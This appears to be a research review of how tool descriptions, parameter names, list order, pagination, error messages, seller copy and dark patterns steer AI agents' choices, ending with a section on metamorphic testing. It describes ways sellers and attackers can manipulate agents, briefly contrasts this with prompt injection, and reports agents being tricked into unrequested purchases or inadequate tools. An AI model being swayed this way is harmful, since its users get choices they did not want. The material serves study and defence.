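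The number of options can also change the effect. With nine answers, the tuned Qwen model moved towards both the low and the high anchor on 66 percent of questions. With three answers, the same as the number of flights in the Copenhagen search, it did so on 12 percent. The base Llama model stayed at about 85 percent in both cases.

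## Can tool designers steer agents without meaning to?

Developers usually name parameters, describe tools and set page sizes just to make the tools work, but these choices can also steer agents by accident. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, choices like these changed which tool an agent called, how much of the output it read and what it did after an error.

### From registry to call

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an application connect to tools from many independent developers. Providers publish their tools in public directories called registries. According to Blankenstein and colleagues, the system usually retrieves a shortlist of tools that seem relevant to the request and puts their listings into the prompt. The model then picks one tool and fills in its parameters.

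The model sees a tool's listing but not the program behind it. In this invented example, both tools send an email to whatever address they receive:

```json
[
  {"name": "mail-k3_send_email", "description": "Send an email.",
   "parameters": {"to": "string", "subject": "string", "body": "string"}},
  {"name": "mail-x1_send_email", "description": "Send an email.",
   "parameters": {"recipient_id": "string", "subject": "string", "body": "string"}}
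]
```

Real listings vary in the same way. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) analysed the listings of 367,174 tools. After removing duplicates, they found 169 email tools named `send_email`, which used 78 different sets of parameters.

### Parameters and names

Li and colleagues tested whether such differences affect the choice of tool. They ran trials in August and September 2026 with GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. All the tools could do the job. Each comparison changed one part of the listing (the server name, tool name, description or parameters) and put every tool in every position equally often.

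When two tools for placing an order differed only in their server or tool names, all five models picked the first-listed one in 92 to 100 percent of trials. The format of the parameters could matter more than position. When one tool took each value as a separate top-level parameter and the other packed the same values into a single object, GPT-5.4 mini chose the tool with separate parameters in 97 percent of trials and the first-listed tool in only 51 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose separate parameters in 76 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash had no clear preference between the two formats but chose the tool with the fuller description 81 percent of the time. Qwen3.7-Plus picked the first-listed tool regardless of how the two differed.

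A single parameter name could also determine which tool the models chose. When one of two email tools used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool in only 1 to 10 percent of trials. When it used `receiver`, they chose it in 35 to 51 percent. The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the models were not simply matching words. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` implies an internal identifier, whereas the user had supplied an email address. The bias against `recipient_id` disappeared when both tools had the same written explanation of the field.

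It is reasonable for a model to avoid `recipient_id` because the name is misleading, but doing so can work against the user. In another test, only one tool had a field for copying in a second person. When the user asked to copy someone in, all five models chose this tool in every valid trial, even when it came second. But when the tool also used `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53 to 67 percent of trials, although the other tool could not send the copy.

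The best form for a parameter also depends on how users phrase their requests. For a tool that proposes changes to a software repository, all five models preferred separate fields for the repository's owner and name when the user gave them separately. When the user gave them as one path, that preference weakened in every model and reversed in Qwen3.7-Plus.

These results complicate advice in Anthropic's developer guide *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents*, which recommends naming a parameter `user_id` instead of `user` to avoid ambiguity. That is sensible if the tool needs an identifier, but adding `_id` to a field that takes an email address may make agents less likely to choose the tool.

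Blankenstein and colleagues had found earlier that parameters mattered least. Replacing only the parameter descriptions with random text changed the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo less than replacing the tool descriptions did. The two findings are compatible because random text removes information, while `recipient_id` gives a wrong hint.

### Empty praise

Registries often contain sales language, which a provider may write for human readers without thinking about agents. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, measured the effect of praise that makes no checkable claim. GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini had to call one of two tools with the same function. Wang added up to four kinds of praise to one tool's description: a superlative ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), a claim of popularity, a vague endorsement and a promise of delighted users. Each trial ran with the tools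 in both orders, and Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

All four kinds together raised the praised tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. On applications that Wang held back until the analysis was final, the increases were 35 and 31 points. A checkable specification, such as a 9 km forecast grid, had about the same effect as one superlative.

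List order had an even larger effect. With identical listings, both models chose the first-listed tool about 72 points more often than the second (roughly 86 percent against 14). In an earlier exploratory experiment, DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models also favoured the first of two neutral listings, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in only 21 percent of trials. In the order-placing task of Li and colleagues, the same Claude model picked the first tool every time when only the names or descriptions differed. As in the shopping experiments, the favoured position depended on the set-up.

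In other trials, the praised tool could not do the job. Neither model ever picked it when it covered the wrong region or language. But when its numerical limit was too small, praise raised nano's share of wrong choices from 16 to 51 percent and mini's from 0 to 21 percent.

Nano picked the inadequate tool more often in some tasks than in others. For a 300 MB file, where one tool accepted up to 5 MB and the other up to 2 GB, it did so in 50 percent of trials without praise and 80 percent with it. For an email to 120 recipients, where the limits were 3 and 500, the figures were 0 and 20 percent. Nano may have done worse with the file because the limits were in different units, but the experiment included too few applications to be sure.

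Wang also tested a display that listed each tool's capabilities and limits as separate fields instead of in a sentence. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the capable tool when the weaker tool's numerical limit was too small. The figures for mini cover only two applications, compared with four for nano.

| Display | Nano, no praise | Nano, weaker tool praised | Mini, no praise | Mini, weaker tool praised |
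|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84 | 49 | 100 | 79 |
| Separate fields | 88 | 75 | 100 | 75 |

Nano could compare limits in prose fairly well when no praise accompanied them. The fields helped nano mainly by weakening the effect of the praise, and they also cut its position preference on these tasks from 71 points to 20. For mini, only removing the praise helped. Wang separated numerical limits from other kinds after seeing the data, so this breakdown needs testing on new data.

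Disclosure had mixed effects in the exploratory experiment. A "Sponsored" label lowered the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models, but by only 3 points in the fifth, DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the agent's instructions that some tools came from commercial partners clearly changed the choices of only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points.

The preregistered experiments used only two small models and lists of two tools. Wang also treats the results as provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise contains no checkable claims.

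### Ordinary edits to descriptions

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, had already found that descriptions could change tool use more than tenfold. They took test questions that each needed one tool, added a second tool identical to the first, and edited only the second tool's description. The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited tool as the original, averaged over both orders:

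| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective one and asks for its use whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "This function is maintained." | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| A longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| A usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| A more professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Several edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

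A developer would write the first sentence to get a tool used more, but the others could appear in any honest listing. Faghih and colleagues note that MCP guidance recommends including usage examples. If two developers are equally diligent but only one mentions maintenance, GPT-4.1 could use that developer's tool four times as much as the other's.

These preferences did not make the models less accurate, because the two tools were the same. GPT-4.1 made a correct call in about 81 percent of cases, both when the two descriptions were identical and when one had the combined edit. The preferences would become a problem if the better-described tool were slower, more expensive or less reliable. Strong wording also swayed a reasoning model, o4-mini, which used the tool with the assertive sentence 17 times as often, on average, as tools with the other descriptions.

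Blankenstein and colleagues followed this up with real services. They assembled ten groups of five tools that could all handle the same requests, such as weather forecasts or translation, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They measured bias as the distance from an even split:

```
bias = ½ · ( |P_1 − 1/K| + |P_2 − 1/K| + ... + |P_K − 1/K| )
```

Here K is the number of tools and P_i is the share of calls that went to tool i. If one of five tools got 60 percent of the calls and the others got 10 percent each, the bias would be ½ · (0.4 + 4 · 0.1) = 0.4, meaning that 40 percent of the calls would have to move to other tools to make the split even. The same formula gives the position bias if P_i is the share that went to the tool in position i of the list.

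Across seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average bias towards particular tools ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, and the position bias ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Position mattered most in groups where no tool stood out, which fits ACES's idea that position acts as a tie-breaker.

Most of the models favoured the same tools, so if a provider's wording happens to suit one model, several may choose its tool more often. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the tool's description resembled the request in meaning, but the measured features together explained less than 40 percent of the variation.

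Promotional wording had little consistent influence in this analysis, which seems to contradict Wang. However, Wang's experiment is better evidence on praise, because Wang added praise to otherwise matched descriptions, while this analysis compared 50 existing tools that differed in many ways.

### Reports that agents leave unopened

Designers also decide how a tool returns its results. To save space in the model's context, many systems write long results to a file and return only a preview or a table of contents. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affected agents that used PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry, to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the tool returned the simulation report, cut only if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In the other, it returned a table of contents, and agents could open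 the parts they wanted.

With the table of contents, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 points for GPT-5.2, though the drop for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no detectable loss.

The three GPT models did not open the report in 42 to 60 percent of runs. They usually read a second file instead, which they had told the simulator to write. This file gave the same values with more digits. In one case the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut the longer number to 2.750, which was one of the wrong options. When cutting off digits led to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option 26 times out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once in 35.

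To check that the agents had not run worse simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued the same run with either the report or the table of contents in the tool result. Accuracy was 71.2 percent with the report and 61.8 percent with the table of contents. GPT-5.2 could still get the report with one call in the second case, so the whole difference came from how the tool delivered it.

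Telling the agents to round correctly did not help. Telling them that the report was the authoritative source made them open it, and when they had seen the right value, they answered correctly about 99 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 returned to its earlier accuracy, but GPT-5.1 recovered only part of its loss. Returning the full report whenever it fitted, with no extra instruction, worked about as well. None of these runs used an explicit reasoning setting, so the effect might be smaller with more reasoning.

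### Sort order and page size

If a tool returns results in pages, its sort order and page size determine what an agent sees first, and the agent may never ask for more. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) reports that coding agents in a collection of session logs never requested a second page after a tool cut its response short. They went straight to the next step of reasoning or editing.

Suppose the flight search from Lisbon to Copenhagen sorts by price and returns one flight per page. The first page holds only flight A, which has a stop. An agent that never requests the second page cannot book the nonstop flight C, even though the tool would have returned it.

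Some agents ask for more results when the prompt encourages it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 36 agents on tasks where the tool showed the first record that matched a user's description, and a second match could be on the next page. Adding one line to the prompt made 23 of the agents act on the first match less often, by more than 20 percentage points. But only seven responded to the line by checking for another match. Six of those fetched the next page in 65 to 100 percent of the runs in which it held one. The line made 16 others less likely to act in general, but did not make them look further.

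What the agent fetched could determine whether it acted. With the added line, Llama 4 Maverick acted in none of the 52 runs in which it fetched the second record and in 24 of the 28 in which it did not.

Anthropic recommends splitting long tool responses into pages, filtering them and limiting their length. Its coding agent, Claude Code, limits each tool response to 25,000 tokens by default. Anthropic also recommends that shortened responses include a hint on how to get the rest, for instance through narrower searches. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that adapts this hint to each agent's tools, because agents otherwise tried recovery steps that were unavailable to them. Both accounts are based on practical experience, not on controlled comparisons of different hints.

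### Error messages

After an error, an agent must decide whether to repeat the call, change it or give up. A call should be retried after a temporary failure, but when a tool's message contained such an error, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases, and one never did. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to see whether the placement of the error contributed to this.

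One study classified errors as temporary, fixable or permanent and wrote one sentence of guidance for each type. It then varied where the note containing the error and guidance appeared, and whether the failed call stayed in the conversation. Llama models often stopped when the failed call was removed, even though the note was the same. Putting the note in a new user message and keeping the failed call avoided this. No arrangement was best for every model.

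Woo and colleagues built the new-message version into the software that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately failing tools, this version raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. These gains are the combined effect of the new placement and the added guidance. It produced no measurable gain on another benchmark, which also included silently corrupted data.

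Evidence on the wording of error messages is mixed. Woo and colleagues cite one study in which feedback that named the permitted alternatives raised the number of repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50. In another study, of agents that wrote database queries, raw error messages worked about as well as messages written to be more helpful. Anthropic advises developers to replace opaque error codes with specific instructions for fixing the call. This seems reasonable, but the benefit probably depends on how much information the original message already contains.

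### How much detail to return

Models can miss the relevant fact in a long response. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) found that accuracy generally fell as a JSON response grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, by 7 percent for GPT-4o and 91 percent for Mistral Large. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), short responses helped when the answer was in the tool's output, because the model had less text to search. But detailed responses often helped when the question was about the state of the environment, because the agent needed fewer steps and had less to keep track of.

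Anthropic's solution is to let the agent choose how much detail a tool returns. In its example, a tool for the messaging service Slack returns either a detailed response of 206 tokens or a concise one of 72, which leaves out the identifiers needed for follow-up calls. Anthropic also reports that replacing arbitrary strings of letters and digits with meaningful names made Claude's retrieval more precise. It found no single best format among XML, JSON and Markdown, and advises developers to test each on their own tasks.

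More detail in a tool's documentation may make little difference once an agent has the right tool. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compared three levels of detail and found that the level of detail accounted for less than 0.1 percent of the variation in agents' scores. That result is about how well agents did a task, so it is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that fuller descriptions can change which tool an agent picks.

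The largest gap in this evidence concerns preset values. By default, a flight tool might search only for nonstop flights or sort results by departure time. Anthropic recommends sensible presets but does not report how often agents change them. The experiments on defaults in shops are only a rough guide, because a shop's default is a visible option, whereas an agent may never notice a preset that has already removed options from the list.

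Anthropic gives one example of an accidental effect on searches. After launching its web search tool, it noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results. Anthropic corrected this by improving the tool's description.

### Design changes that the evidence supports

Registries can show capabilities and limits in separate fields, in units users are likely to use. In Wang's experiment, fields without sales text raised how often nano chose the capable tool from 49 to 88 percent. The fields help only if they are accurate, and Wang did not test how a registry would verify them. Faghih and colleagues propose adding records of how each tool has performed for other agents, which a provider could not change by rewriting the tool's description.

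Registries can also keep providers' sales text out of the selection step while still showing it to people. Asking providers to leave it out is unlikely to work because, as Wang points out, each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do, even though the advantage cancels out once they all do it. A registry also can't count on every agent to ignore the praise, since it serves many different agents.

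If the order of a list means nothing, the system can randomise it. A model that always takes the first of two tools will then split its calls evenly between them. Randomising does not improve any single choice, and it would harm a list ranked by relevance.

Blankenstein and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which a small model first removes the tools that can't handle the request and software then picks one of the rest at random. The filter almost never kept an unsuitable tool, but it dropped 11 percent of the suitable ones. Random choice is fair to the user only if the remaining tools are interchangeable. If one costs more or fails more often, the agent should compare them on those facts.

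## What can sellers and attackers gain by changing presentation?

In a 2025 experiment, one AI-written edit to a product's description raised the product's share of agents' purchases by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average, with no change to the product or its price. Deceptive web design can have much larger effects. On the harshest of three benchmarks, it led most agents to unrequested results in well over half of their runs.

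Neither method has to give the agent an instruction, as prompt injection does. In prompt injection, an attacker plants commands in text the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's request. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, add that injection removes options the agent would otherwise have had, while a nudge leaves them all open. Their example of a nudge is a seller who adds "high customer satisfaction" to a listing, which may be true.

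A filter that looks for commands would let this phrase through, and blocking the phrase would deprive buyers of an honest and useful claim. Syed and Yasaei found that models mostly treat a tool's text as data rather than orders, but that offers little protection here because an agent is supposed to base its choice on the data. The line between presentation and commands is not perfectly sharp, since some deceptive pop-ups do tell visitors to press a button.

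### One edit to a description

Allouah and colleagues tested seller edits to product descriptions in the ACES shop. In each of the eight product categories, an agent first made 200 purchases with the products in shuffled positions. The researchers then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They gave a second model, acting as the seller, a screenshot of the page, the product's features and every competitor's share of sales. They told it to rewrite the product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The agent then shopped through the same 200 layouts again with the new description.

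The edited product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and agent. In the other six, the share rose by 9 to 24 points. With eight products on the page, an equal share would be 12.5 percent, so the largest gain was almost twice an equal share.

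Better information may explain some of these gains. The seller model had the product's full list of features, so it could have added true facts that the original description left out. It also had every rival's sales figures, which an ordinary seller would not. A platform would have them, and Allouah and colleagues suggest that platforms might start to optimise titles and images for sellers.

### Do models prefer text written by models?

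If agents favour the style of language models, a seller could gain by having a model write the listing. Laurito and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human text and a model's text, with each pair shown in both orders. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges.

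Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices and found no clear evidence that models also favour their own writing over that of other models. For products, a model's text beat the human text 78.8 percent of the time when that same model was choosing and 77.5 percent of the time when another model was. Across all three kinds of item, the own-model advantage was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

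The pooled test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a five-point advantage, so a large preference for a model's own writing is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The evidence is weakest for films, where the estimate was 5.4 points and the test had less power. The models were also old, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B.

Sellers benefit more when models prefer the same style of writing, because one listing can then appeal to many agents at once. If each model preferred its own prose, a listing written for one would be less appealing to the others.

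### Measuring influence in bits

Frey and Ethayarajh looked for signs that real sellers had already adapted. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without materially worsening the environment for people. The definition depends on effect, not intent, so it includes accidental changes and wording that sellers copied from successful rivals.

Their measure starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender can influence a rational receiver by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a shop has ten mugs, three good and seven bad, and an agent buys any mug that is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without labels, it buys none. If the seller labels only the good mugs, it buys three. If the seller labels the three good mugs and three of the bad ones, a labelled mug has an even chance of being good, so the agent buys six. The seller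 sells twice as many mugs as it would by labelling only the good ones, even though the agent knows the labelling rule and reasons correctly.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for free text. Frey and Ethayarajh instead measure how well a language model can predict an agent's decision from a listing. They use a quantity called usable information, which counts only what a particular reader can extract. Encrypting a sentence, for instance, does not destroy its information, but a reader without the key can't use it. For one listing, the measure is

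```
bits = log2 P(decision, given the text) − log2 P(decision, without the text)
```

If "select" and "pass" are equally common, a model that has not seen the listing's text gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model gives the agent's actual decision a probability of 0.8 after reading the text, the listing carries log2(0.8) − log2(0.5) = 0.68 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

The data included more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, about 1.06 million of them from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GPT-5-mini read samples from both periods and decided which listings to select. The researchers kept equal numbers of selected and rejected listings, then trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on each period to predict the decisions. On about 20,000 listings held back for testing, the average rose from 0.645 bits for the older listings to 0.788 for the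 newer ones, about 40 percent of the largest possible increase. This corresponds to a rise from about 78 to 86 percent in the typical probability that Llama gave to the actual decision.

A rise in bits does not by itself show that a seller has persuaded the agent. The proof that connects the measure to Bayesian persuasion assumes that the sender and receiver have the same goal, whereas the mug seller profits from a conflict of interest. Frey and Ethayarajh also acknowledge that decisions can become more predictable because poor listings are easier to reject.

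The sample sizes support this possibility. Balancing the data to include equal numbers of each decision cut the 500,000 listings from each period to about 154,000 in the older period and 45,000 in the newer one. If the researchers kept every listing with the rarer decision, that decision made up about 15 percent of the older listings and under 5 percent of the newer ones. The prompt told GPT-5-mini to be very selective, so the rarer decision was probably "select". If so, the model selected newer listings less often, perhaps because the mix of goods had changed.

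### What the controls rule out

Frey and Ethayarajh ran several comparisons to test other explanations:

| Comparison | Change in bits |
|---|---|
| Etsy listings before and after ChatGPT's release | 0.143 |
| The same, adjusted for price, reviews, rating and discounts | 0.117 |
| Older listings before and after GPT-5-mini rewrote them | 0.018 |
| US drug labels before and after ChatGPT's release | 0.003 |
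| People's estimates of how predictable their own choices were | −0.015 |

The drug labels follow official templates, so their writers had little room to adapt. The labels showed no change, so the method is unlikely to produce a rise by itself. The rewriting test suggests that AI copywriting is not the explanation, as does a commercial detector that flagged fewer than 4 percent of the newer listings as mostly AI-written. This does not contradict Laurito and colleagues, because models can favor a style without their decisions becoming easier to predict.

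In the human comparison, 525 people who passed a consistency check each judged ten older and ten newer listings. After each choice, they estimated the chance that someone who had the listing and knew a few facts about them could have guessed their choice. Their estimates were slightly lower for the newer listings, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the newer listings were not noticeably worse for people, but it is weak evidence that only machines gained. People rated their own predictability, whereas a trained model measured the machine's, so an improvement that helped both might have shown up only in the machine's results.

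None of the controls account for how the data were collected. The vendor supplied the older and newer listings as two separate sets, so any difference in how it compiled them would look like a jump at ChatGPT's release. In the researchers' summary, no older listing had more than 56 reviews but one newer listing had 14,068, which is odd because the older listings had had more time to collect reviews. The flat results from 2019 to 2022 are evidence against a gradual trend, but they can't rule out a break between the sets.

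The timing only partly fits the idea that sellers are adapting to agents. The measure jumped in early 2023, when ChatGPT could not yet browse live listings, then declined until early 2024. It rose again around the launch of ChatGPT Search in October 2024, which fits better. Etsy also influences how its sellers write. Morton, in *Etsy Gives Guidance On Listing Best Practices*, describes new advice on titles and an optional tool that can rewrite many titles at once. If sellers used the tool before the researchers collected their data in November 2025, it could have contributed to the rise.

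The study therefore gives good evidence that GPT-5-mini's decisions were easier to predict from the newer set of listings, but only suggestive evidence that sellers were adapting to agents.

### When every seller optimises

Allouah and colleagues changed one product at a time and note that simultaneous edits could strengthen or weaken the effect. The choice model they fitted to ACES shows what would happen in the simplest case. Suppose eight identical products each have 12.5 percent of sales, and an edit makes a product 1.6 times as attractive to the agent:

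| Who edits | Share of a seller who edits (%) | Share of a seller who does not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 12.5 |
| One seller | 18.6 | 11.6 |
| All but one | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| Everybody | 12.5 | – |

Each seller gains by editing what agents see, but the advantage cancels out once all sellers do it, as with the praise in tool listings that Wang studied. They will still have paid for the edits, and may have to pay again whenever a model update changes what agents prefer.

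Real sellers would not benefit equally from editing their descriptions, because most edits in ACES had no effect and a few had a large one. Sales could shift towards products whose descriptions happen to suit the popular models. Instead of selling more, a seller could also raise its price, up to the point where the increase cancels the cue's effect.

Buyers could benefit if the competition led sellers to state useful facts more clearly. But if it only leads sellers of good and bad products to use the same appealing phrases, those phrases no longer indicate quality, and an agent that still responds to them will choose worse products.

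### Deceptive web design

Some websites use dark patterns, interfaces that mislead or pressure visitors into choices they did not intend. A shop might add a warranty to the basket without asking, or hide the button that declines a subscription. Three benchmarks have tested agents on such designs, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents against dark patterns in 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks on archived copies of real sites. Each generated task also had a clean version without the dark pattern, and in these the six agents completed at least 98 percent of tasks and never ended up with the unwanted result. With the patterns present, they ended up with it in 60 to 79 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for people. The archived sites had no clean versions, but the rates were similar, at 55 to 71 percent for agents and 33 percent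 for people.

In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, all using GPT-4o, on TrickyArena, a set of four purpose-built websites. The sites contain 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on and off. With one pattern switched on, the agents fell for it 41 percent of the time on average. The researchers report no comparison with humans.

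In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites and tested five agents and 29 people on tasks drawn from a set of 313. Most participants believed the patterns belonged to the sites. Agents fell for 32 to 38 percent of the patterns and people for 32.5 percent, with no detectable overall difference. The benchmark had no version without the patterns, so it can't show how often an agent would have made the same choice anyway.

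GPT-5 fell for 71 percent of the generated patterns in DECEPTICON and 32 percent of those in SusBench. People did about equally well on both, so the DECEPTICON patterns were evidently not harder for everybody. The two studies used different sites, different kinds of pattern, and different software to connect GPT-5 to the browser, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models were more susceptible. The patterns succeeded in 38.5 percent of runs with the smallest Qwen-2.5-VL model and 73.7 percent with the largest. But low susceptibility can mean that an agent is incompetent rather than careful. The smallest model completed only 11.7 percent of its tasks, so about half or more of its runs achieved neither the user's goal nor the site's. In TrickyArena, the two most susceptible agents completed more than 70 percent of tasks on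 sites without dark patterns, while the WebArena agent, one of the least susceptible, completed 31 percent. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of weak agents that had avoided a pattern but failed the task, and found that most had stalled or never reached the trap.

### Emphasis, obstruction and hidden charges

The overall rates combine very different designs. A large button or a claim of popularity only emphasises an option. A hidden fee withholds a fact the agent needs, and an obstacle makes the user's preferred option harder to reach. Only emphasis is a matter of presentation in the strict sense, because it leaves the facts and the available actions alone. The table shows how often each design worked, in percent:

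| Design | Benchmark | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prominent button | SusBench | 0–5 | 0 |
| Fake social proof | SusBench | 6–7 | 9 |
| Social proof | DECEPTICON | 60–94 | 18 |
| Urgency | DECEPTICON | 50–88 | 23 |
| Confusing wording | SusBench | 48–66 | 53 |
| Preselected extra | SusBench | 63–87 | 56 |
| Added costs or products | DECEPTICON | 50–86 | 55 |
| Hidden information | SusBench | 85–92 | 82 |
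| Obstruction | DECEPTICON | 86–100 | 44 |

In SusBench, concealment usually worked on both agents and people, while emphasis almost never did. The figure for hidden information partly reflects strict scoring, because an agent failed if it never clicked the text that revealed the extra detail, even though it may have seen no reason to click.

Social proof had little effect in SusBench but was very effective in DECEPTICON, perhaps because the tasks differed. In the example given in SusBench, the claim of popularity promoted a free trial, which an agent could decline. Some DECEPTICON tasks asked for the "best" product, so the agent had to choose one and could treat the claim as evidence. In one such task, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed an urgent pop-up as marketing when it had a small reasoning budget. With a much larger budget, it closed the pop-up but later took the promotion as a hint that the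 product was worthwhile, and bought it. This fits the earlier finding that cues work best when nothing else determines the choice.

Whether a trick works can also depend on the form in which the agent receives the page. Two SusBench agents that saw only screenshots fell for about a third of the pop-up advertisements, compared with at most 7 percent for the three agents that also received the page's HTML elements. Those elements could have made a faint close button easier to find. The screenshot agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, failing 16 percent of the time, compared with 31 to 55 percent for the other three. In some of these cases, the software had marked out the button for the agent but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it.

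### Who is responsible when an agent is deceived?

Guo and colleagues argue that existing law is well suited to handling designs that hide information from consumers. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The European Union has the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the Digital Services Act. The enforcement actions they cite involve people, such as customers who did not realise their subscriptions had renewed.

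They consider it unclear who is accountable when an agent accepts a subscription its user did not want. It could be the company that designed the page or the developer whose agent missed the trick. They suggest that future rules may need to set standards for both.

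## How can an agent's sensitivity to presentation be tested?

A tester often can't mark an agent's choice right or wrong. For example, nobody can say for certain which of the three flights to Copenhagen is best for a traveller who wants "a sensible price". But the tester knows that the choice should not depend on the order in which the server lists the flights. Metamorphic testing uses this kind of knowledge. The tester runs a system on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the system again and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be.

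T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 for software whose correct output is unknown. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example of a program that squares numbers, which should return the same result for a number and its negative. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation, and it can check any number of inputs without anyone working out the correct answers.

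Terragni's group applied 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes-2 in about 560,000 tests on language tasks. The average failure rate was 18 percent, but when the group checked 937 failures by hand, only about 62 percent were real errors. A test can report a false failure when a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning or when two different answers are both acceptable.

### Changes that should not matter

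Five changes to a tool's output are useful for testing agents, but each is irrelevant only under certain conditions:

| Change | Irrelevant if | Could matter if |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | The order is random or alphabetical, and the agent sees the whole list | The server ranks by relevance or cuts the list short |
| Reword a fact | Each wording implies the other | One wording adds, omits or hints at something |
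| Change the units | The conversion is exact | Rounding changes a value, or a new currency brings a card fee |
| Move a default | The agent knows that the default is random and can decline it for free | The default could be advice from someone better informed |
| Add an empty label | The tool's documentation says the label means nothing | The label sounds like an endorsement |

Rewording is the easiest of these to get wrong, because it can change the information as well as the presentation. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) compared two ways of reporting the same search of a historical archive. One version began "Found 20 document(s)", and the other included the fact that these were the first 20 of 4,772. The comparison covered 24 similar cases, run five times per version with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fuller wording reduced unsupported claims by 62 to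 92 percentage points, depending on the type of omission. The agents were right to answer differently, because the fuller version contained facts that the other left out. It also included some instructions on how to use those facts.

The tester needs to include changes that should matter as well as irrelevant ones. An agent that always books the first flight in the list will pass every test in the table except reordering, because it ignores everything but position. An example of a change that should matter is a drop in flight B's fare from 212 to 150 euros, which should make the agent more likely to book it, or at least no less likely.

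An agent's success rate may not reveal whether presentation steers its choices. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) point out in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that two agents can earn the same score with different strategies. If the best kettle in a shop has both the highest rating and the best-seller badge, an agent that compares ratings and an agent that follows badges will both buy it. Moving the badge to another kettle distinguishes the two agents, because only the one that follows badges will change its choice.

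### A worked test

Suppose a tester has 200 flight searches that each return two suitable flights, and picks one flight in each search as the target. The agent handles each search twice, once with the target listed second and once with it listed first. The (invented) results are:

| Agent's choice | Searches |
|---|---|
| Target in both runs | 90 |
| Other flight in both runs | 64 |
| Target only when listed first | 38 |
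| Target only when listed second | 8 |

Swapping the order moved the choice towards the first-listed flight in 38 searches and away from it in 8. The usual calculations are:

```
flip rate           = (38 + 8) / 200 = 23%
net shift           = (38 − 8) / 200 = 15 percentage points
standard error      = √[(38 + 8) − (38 − 8)² / 200] / 200
                    = 3.2 percentage points
McNemar's statistic = (38 − 8)² / (38 + 8) = 19.6
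```

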